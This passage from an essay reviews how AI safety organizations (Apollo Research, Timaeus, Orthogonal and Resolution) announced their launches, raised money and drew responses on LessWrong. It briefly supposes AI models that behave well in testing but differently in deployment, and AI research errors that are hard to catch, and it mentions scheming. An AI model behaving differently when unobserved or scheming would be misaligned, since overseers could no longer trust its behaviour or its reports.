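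In its launch post, Apollo had said it would leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, within 6 to 12 months, but this took more than two and a half years. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, because as a nonprofit it would struggle to meet growing demand for its work. It had raised its first round of investment, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, and was setting up a separate team to sell safety products. The first would monitor AI agents that write code, a product Apollo had not suggested in its launch post.

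Apollo pointed out, fairly, that it had discussed this possibility in public since 2023, and donors who read the launch post had been warned. But the post had also described the danger that the change made real. An evaluator that hopes to sell products to AI companies has a reason not to offend them. Apollo's main safeguard is to reserve two board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Only one of these seats existed at the time, on a board of three, and it went to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been an official adviser to Apollo in 2024.

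### Timaeus, October 2023

Timaeus announced its launch in late October 2023, when it already had much of what new organizations usually seek through a launch post. Its founders had helped organize a conference in Berkeley that summer, a retreat in Amsterdam in September and a hackathon in Melbourne in October. They had already presented their research agenda in an earlier post and finished a round of hiring for research assistants. They also had a $142,000 grant through Manifund, led by four donors including Hubinger and Abramovitch. Again, the funding followed personal acquaintance, as Hubinger had supervised the executive director, Jesse Hoogland, and was one of Timaeus's advisers.

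Timaeus works on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many internal settings can produce the same behavior. It measures a solution's complexity with a number called the learning coefficient. Researchers in developmental interpretability use these ideas to track how structure forms inside a network during training, hoping to notice when a dangerous ability or value begins to appear.

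The plan assumed that important structures form in phase transitions, which are sudden changes from one state to another, as when water freezes. The launch post said the strongest known criticism was that nobody had shown how common these transitions are or whether they are a useful target for alignment research. One reader asked whether anyone had established that they happen at all outside toy models. Researchers often see the error rate hold steady, drop quickly and level off again, but a curve with this shape does not prove a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

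The reply from Timaeus distinguished two meanings:

- **Dynamical transitions** happen during training. The network stays near one solution for a while and then moves to another, which often produces the curve the reader had described.
- **Bayesian transitions** depend on the amount of data. With few examples, the theory favors a simple solution that makes more errors. Past some critical number of examples, the balance of probability shifts suddenly to a more complex solution that makes fewer.

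The theory connects the two meanings. If training moves from one solution to another that makes fewer errors, a Bayesian transition should underlie the move as long as the second solution has the higher learning coefficient. Researchers can test this claim because they can estimate the coefficient. Timaeus had done so in a toy model. It conceded that nobody had yet established such transitions in realistic networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist. The reader accepted the distinction but wished people would say which meaning they intended.

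Someone else worried that there might be so many small transitions that a detector would go off constantly. Timaeus thought the large ones would be easier to find, but said its agenda could fail if all the transitions that matter for safety were small, because studying those would take far more computing power or much more sophisticated methods. This was a better answer than Conjecture had given to a similar technical question, because readers could follow the reasoning and knew what result would count against it.

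One reader in the thread asked what Timaeus needed besides money, and Timaeus requested advice on building a scientific institution, especially one spread across several countries. Another reader thought that publishing everything by default would be risky. Timaeus replied that it decided whether to publish project by project, which the post had not made clear.

Four months later Timaeus published an update that returned to its two main uncertainties. The first was whether the theory was of any use for real neural networks. The team and its collaborators could now accurately estimate the learning coefficient in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, though these are much simpler than language models. The second was whether structure forms in phase transitions. The researchers had found previously hidden stages of development in two small transformers, the type of network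 behind modern language models. But the changes were not always fast in terms of training steps, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. It no longer expected all structure to form this way, only enough to make the approach worthwhile.

The new name partly met the reader's request for more precise language, though the comment may not have prompted the change. Timaeus also disclosed in the update that the first two papers listed were mostly or entirely finished before the launch. Without that note, readers could easily have credited the new organization with work that its members and collaborators would have done anyway. Timaeus concluded that it was now more confident in its agenda, but it was judging its own results.

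By then it had six people, paid well below the usual rates and had enough money to last until October. Open Philanthropy later gave it two grants totaling $1,557,000. In June 2026 its founders helped launch Sequent, a larger alignment organization, in a post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

### Orthogonal, April 2023

Apollo and Timaeus are easy to cite as good launches because both produced well-documented work for years. Orthogonal launched before both, on 19 April 2023 according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Its founder, Tamsin Leake, wanted to solve alignment through agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to have goals and act on them. Orthogonal's description of its plan takes about a minute to read. The central project, QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals), was an attempt to define a goal mathematically,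 with enough precision that even a superintelligent AI could safely pursue it.

Leake expected significant progress within "months to years" and hoped to hire researchers and run a fellowship. The post included a request for funding but no budget and no milestone by which an outsider could judge progress.

At first, readers and funders treated Orthogonal much like Apollo Research and Timaeus. The table combines scores from LessWrong's *Organization Updates* with the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) planned for the second half of that year, including those from the related Lightspeed Grants program.

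| Organization | Launch post on LessWrong | Planned grants |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 217 points, 11 comments | $882,500 |
| Orthogonal | 217 points, 4 comments | $713,000 |
| Timaeus | 188 points, 15 comments | $455,400 |

Orthogonal's announcement matched the score of Apollo's but drew only four comments, one of them from a bot. Leake's EA Forum post received 38 points and no comments. One LessWrong reader was sad about the lack of discussion and thought people felt they had to understand difficult research before commenting. Votes can therefore reflect goodwill toward a plan that few voters have examined.

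Orthogonal's launch thread contains the clearest link between a launch and a donation in these three cases. A reader had dismissed Orthogonal as too similar to MIRI, which had made little progress on related problems. Another user persuaded this reader to take a closer look, and Leake's more important research posts changed the reader's mind. The reader still gave the group a low chance of making a difference, but thought its ideas distinctive enough to pursue and donated $15,000.

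Orthogonal published an explanation of its strategy soon after the launch, followed by a mathematical version of QACI. After that it published much less. For 2024, the *Shallow review* listed two people working on QACI and a single output, an essay on one of its technical problems. The review put QACI's publicly announced funding at $55,000, far below the amount in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table. In April 2026 the newest essay in Leake's list of posts on LessWrong was apparently still the one from 2024.

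Orthogonal doesn't seem to have formally ended. In March 2026, Leake's Alignment Forum profile still gave the title of co-founder and head of research. On the group's donation page, *Orthogonal*, Leake was still using the launch text and still expected significant progress within months to years. Some work may have continued in private, since Orthogonal had said from the beginning that it would be cautious about publishing. But almost three years after the launch, a donor reading that page could not have told how much of the original plan was still active.

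Cases like this are easy to miss because people looking for examples of launch posts tend to start from organizations they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that lasted. AISafety.com's directory of the field helps correct for this by including a "graveyard" of discontinued projects, as *Map of AI Safety v2* explains. However, the maintainers rely partly on readers to report changes, and readers have little to report when a group goes quiet without announcing that it has closed.

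## Launches from 2024 to 2026: Sequent and the use of other channels

Timaeus had six people in early 2024. On 10 June 2026 its leaders and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, announced a far larger nonprofit called Sequent. They wanted to raise $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Two weeks later they changed the nonprofit's name to Resolution.

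Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. At OpenAI and DeepMind, he helped establish the now-standard technique of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

### The case for one large organization

In its launch post, Resolution argued that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that alignment might not be ready. The founders thought that most of the AI companies' methods were reactive. Such methods can work well, but they give little insight into when they will fail. A model that behaves well in training and testing might behave differently on long tasks in the outside world, where conditions are hard to control. Resolution wanted principled reasons to expect good behavior to carry over before anyone trained a superintelligence.

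Some of those reasons might come from a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, which Timaeus studies. Others might come from asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution did not expect to prove them for neural networks either. It planned to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it could.

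Several small groups could do this work separately, so the founders had to explain why they wanted a big one. Their best example is debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can supervise them. Game theory might show that honest argument is the stable outcome, but this does not help if practical training never reaches that outcome, and whether it does is a question for learning theory. The founders pointed out that if separate organizations exchange ideas every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will do so very few times.

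They also had practical reasons for wanting one large organization. Resolution intended to have AI do much of the research, which takes skilled engineers and a lot of computing power. AI companies might not share their best models with a group that lacked strong security, and a large organization could spread the cost of security over many projects. Raising money would also be easier for one big organization than for several small ones.

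The debate example is persuasive because it identifies a particular gap in one field that another might fill. The evidence that a single employer is the best way to fill such gaps is weaker, and consists mainly of the founders' experience of working together. The founders also worried about losing what makes small teams succeed, so they planned to give a few research directors substantial control over their own hiring, culture and research. Giving the directors more independence will also make Resolution more like the separate groups it was supposed to improve on.

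### How the founders said it could fail

The founders called their research directions "bets" and wrote that all of them could fail. They knew of no approach highly likely to succeed by itself. Their theories would describe simplified cases, so even a formal proof would leave doubts that an experiment could reduce.

The founders were also unsure about automating alignment research. They argued that if AGI is possible, automated alignment research is possible "by definition". That is true but does not help much because, as they acknowledged, AI might become dangerous before it becomes good at alignment. Their evidence from recent progress was more useful. Coding agents had become good enough to run experiments, and AI had just disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry. But a researcher also has to decide which theorems are worth proving and which experiments worth running. The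 founders thought AI was still worse at this than the best people, and that its errors of judgment could be very hard to catch, even if it was not scheming. Jacob Pfau, one of the founders, had posted a paper on this problem, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, less than four weeks before the launch.

Resolution might also harm the rest of the field. Experienced researchers were scarce, and it would compete for people that other new organizations needed as founders. It did not plan to hire people who still needed a lot of mentoring, so it might leave fewer opportunities for them. The founders asked readers how the field could create positions for younger researchers with their own ideas. They also asked readers to apply for jobs and to suggest research areas the founders had missed. They gave their fundraising target but did not ask for donations.

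These admissions are unusually frank, but the founders did not say what result or date would lead them to abandon a bet. This omission matters more for a portfolio than for a single project, because Resolution can replace a failed research direction with a new one, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the organization as a whole is succeeding.

### Many votes and few comments

A week after the launch, the post had 276 points on LessWrong and two comments. The launch posts for Apollo Research and Orthogonal had each received fewer points but more comments.

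The few comments were friendly. One reader called the agenda promising, recommended a list of people who understood the risks of superintelligence, and suggested adding research on what goals a powerful AI should have. The replies discussed who belonged on the list. Another reader liked the idea that a single organization would have to develop a unified view of the whole alignment problem. Nobody challenged the case for size or automation, and the founders did not reply. Perhaps readers thought the post had already dealt with the main objections, or few felt qualified to assess a plan that ranged from game theory to deep learning.

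Publicity led to one clear change, a new name for Irving's group. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that after their announcement, the founders discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a company called Sequent about a month earlier. That company worked on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software. The two groups talked before the change. In the comments, a reader reported that a security warning had blocked the new website. Irving's team asked for details, and the reader found that the problem seemed to affect only one Wi-Fi network.

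### What the other channels offered

The LessWrong post linked to Resolution's website, where the founders could publish the same argument next to their job listings and revise it at any time. A forum adds votes, public replies and readers who already know the field. The Alignment Forum copy put the plan in front of technical researchers, the people Resolution most wanted to hire. Forum posts can also be edited. A copy from launch day uses the name Sequent throughout, while the later version uses Resolution and includes a note about the change. This edit was harmless and the founders disclosed it, but a less careful organization could revise a prediction in the same way.

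Newsletters and blogs can carry a launch to people who don't read either forum. Five days after the announcement, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, used the announcement's phrase "Alignment is not on track" in its headline. Clark thought the industry was coping reasonably well with current failures but would need much better alignment techniques if AI began to build its own successors. He also valued Resolution's independence, because an independent organization could raise the alarm if the leading companies did something dangerous. This was a notable endorsement from a founder of one of those companies, but Clark chose what to emphasize, and readers of the newsletter could not question Irving.

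By early August, Resolution was looking for a chief operating officer through *Open Thread 445* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's widely read blog. It wanted people who had led a startup through several rounds of investment, expanded a research nonprofit from 20 to 200 people, or run operations at a leading AI company. Someone with that background may have no reason to read an 11-minute essay about alignment theory. Resolution also reached EA Forum readers when Tom Reed posted an interview with Irving by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and included a link to Resolution's jobs. In the interview, Irving argued that governments should already be slowing the race toward superintelligence, which he expected in roughly two to three years. An interview can cover a founder's opinions at length but may have little to do with the organization's plan.

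A well-known founder can launch an organization without posting on the forums. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy through a statement a few paragraphs long. They promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to advance its abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They did not explain how they would make it safe, how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if it fell behind. Unlike Conjecture's founders, they did not hold an AMA, so outsiders had little to evaluate except the founders' reputations.

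### The $160 million grant

At its launch, Resolution was still hoping to raise its first $100–150 million. After changing its name, it published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, which describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs.

It is less clear whether the launch post helped. Resolution reported that six weeks passed between its first conversation with the funder and confirmation of the grant. Astral Codex Ten mentioned the grant no later than 3 August, so that conversation must have taken place by about 22 June, at most 12 days after the launch and possibly before it. The post could have prompted the conversation, but Coefficient Giving already knew the founders, having funded Timaeus.

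The base grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund research elsewhere and support shared community infrastructure. The founders had said in the launch post only that they might explore such grants, as one way to offset a large organization's advantage in raising money.

The grant also complicates Resolution's independence. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly because "we might need to yell", which would be easier from outside. But Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. It hoped to find more sources later, and pointed to money that might soon reach AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich when Anthropic went public. These donors' wealth would come from companies that Resolution might need to criticize, though they might be happy to fund that criticism. Resolution also needs those companies' cooperation to use their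 best models.

### When people are scarcer than money

Coefficient Giving's spending suggests that Resolution was part of a wider change. The funder reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The grant to Resolution was the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, more than double what the funder had given it over the previous four years.

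Coefficient Giving now sees a shortage of people and organizations. It wrote that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that its job includes helping to create organizations that ought to exist but don't. It launched Project Tailwind to look for people who might found ambitious AI safety organizations and offer them funding. It thought that many employees of leading AI companies, in particular, could do more good by starting their own projects. Coefficient Giving has an interest in this view because it needs projects to fund, but the founders of Resolution also described experienced researchers as a bottleneck.

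A founder with the right reputation may not need a launch post. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Faster decisions save founders from the months of fundraising that Apollo went through, but they also leave less time for anyone outside the funder to find a flaw. Apollo's donors on Manifund had a reason to ask hard questions in public, which no other donor has when one funder pays for everything.

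Launch posts are still useful mostly for recruitment and coordination. Resolution could use its post to tell other groups which areas it hoped to cover, invite researchers to propose new ones, and give job applicants enough detail to decide whether they agreed with the plan. It had almost 30 staff by early August, but this is weak evidence that the post attracted anyone, because Resolution had also merged with Timaeus and an unknown share of the staff came from the founding teams.

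One group of later recruits published its own small launch post, Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. It introduced five researchers, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who would continue MIRI's theoretical work on understanding minds. The team planned to hire interns and junior researchers later, which could partly make up for Resolution's original decision not to recruit people who needed substantial mentoring.

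Gillen also raised an objection that no one had made in the comments on the original launch. He had worried that Resolution's work on automating alignment research might improve AI's general abilities and so leave less time to make AI safe. This worry is reasonable because an AI that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for other AI research. Gillen's best guess was that Resolution would make good use of existing AI without improving it, but he wrote that the team's decision to join was not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else at Resolution. He thought that most AI safety research, including his own, was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and that delaying superintelligence was generally more important. Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions with the team about automation.
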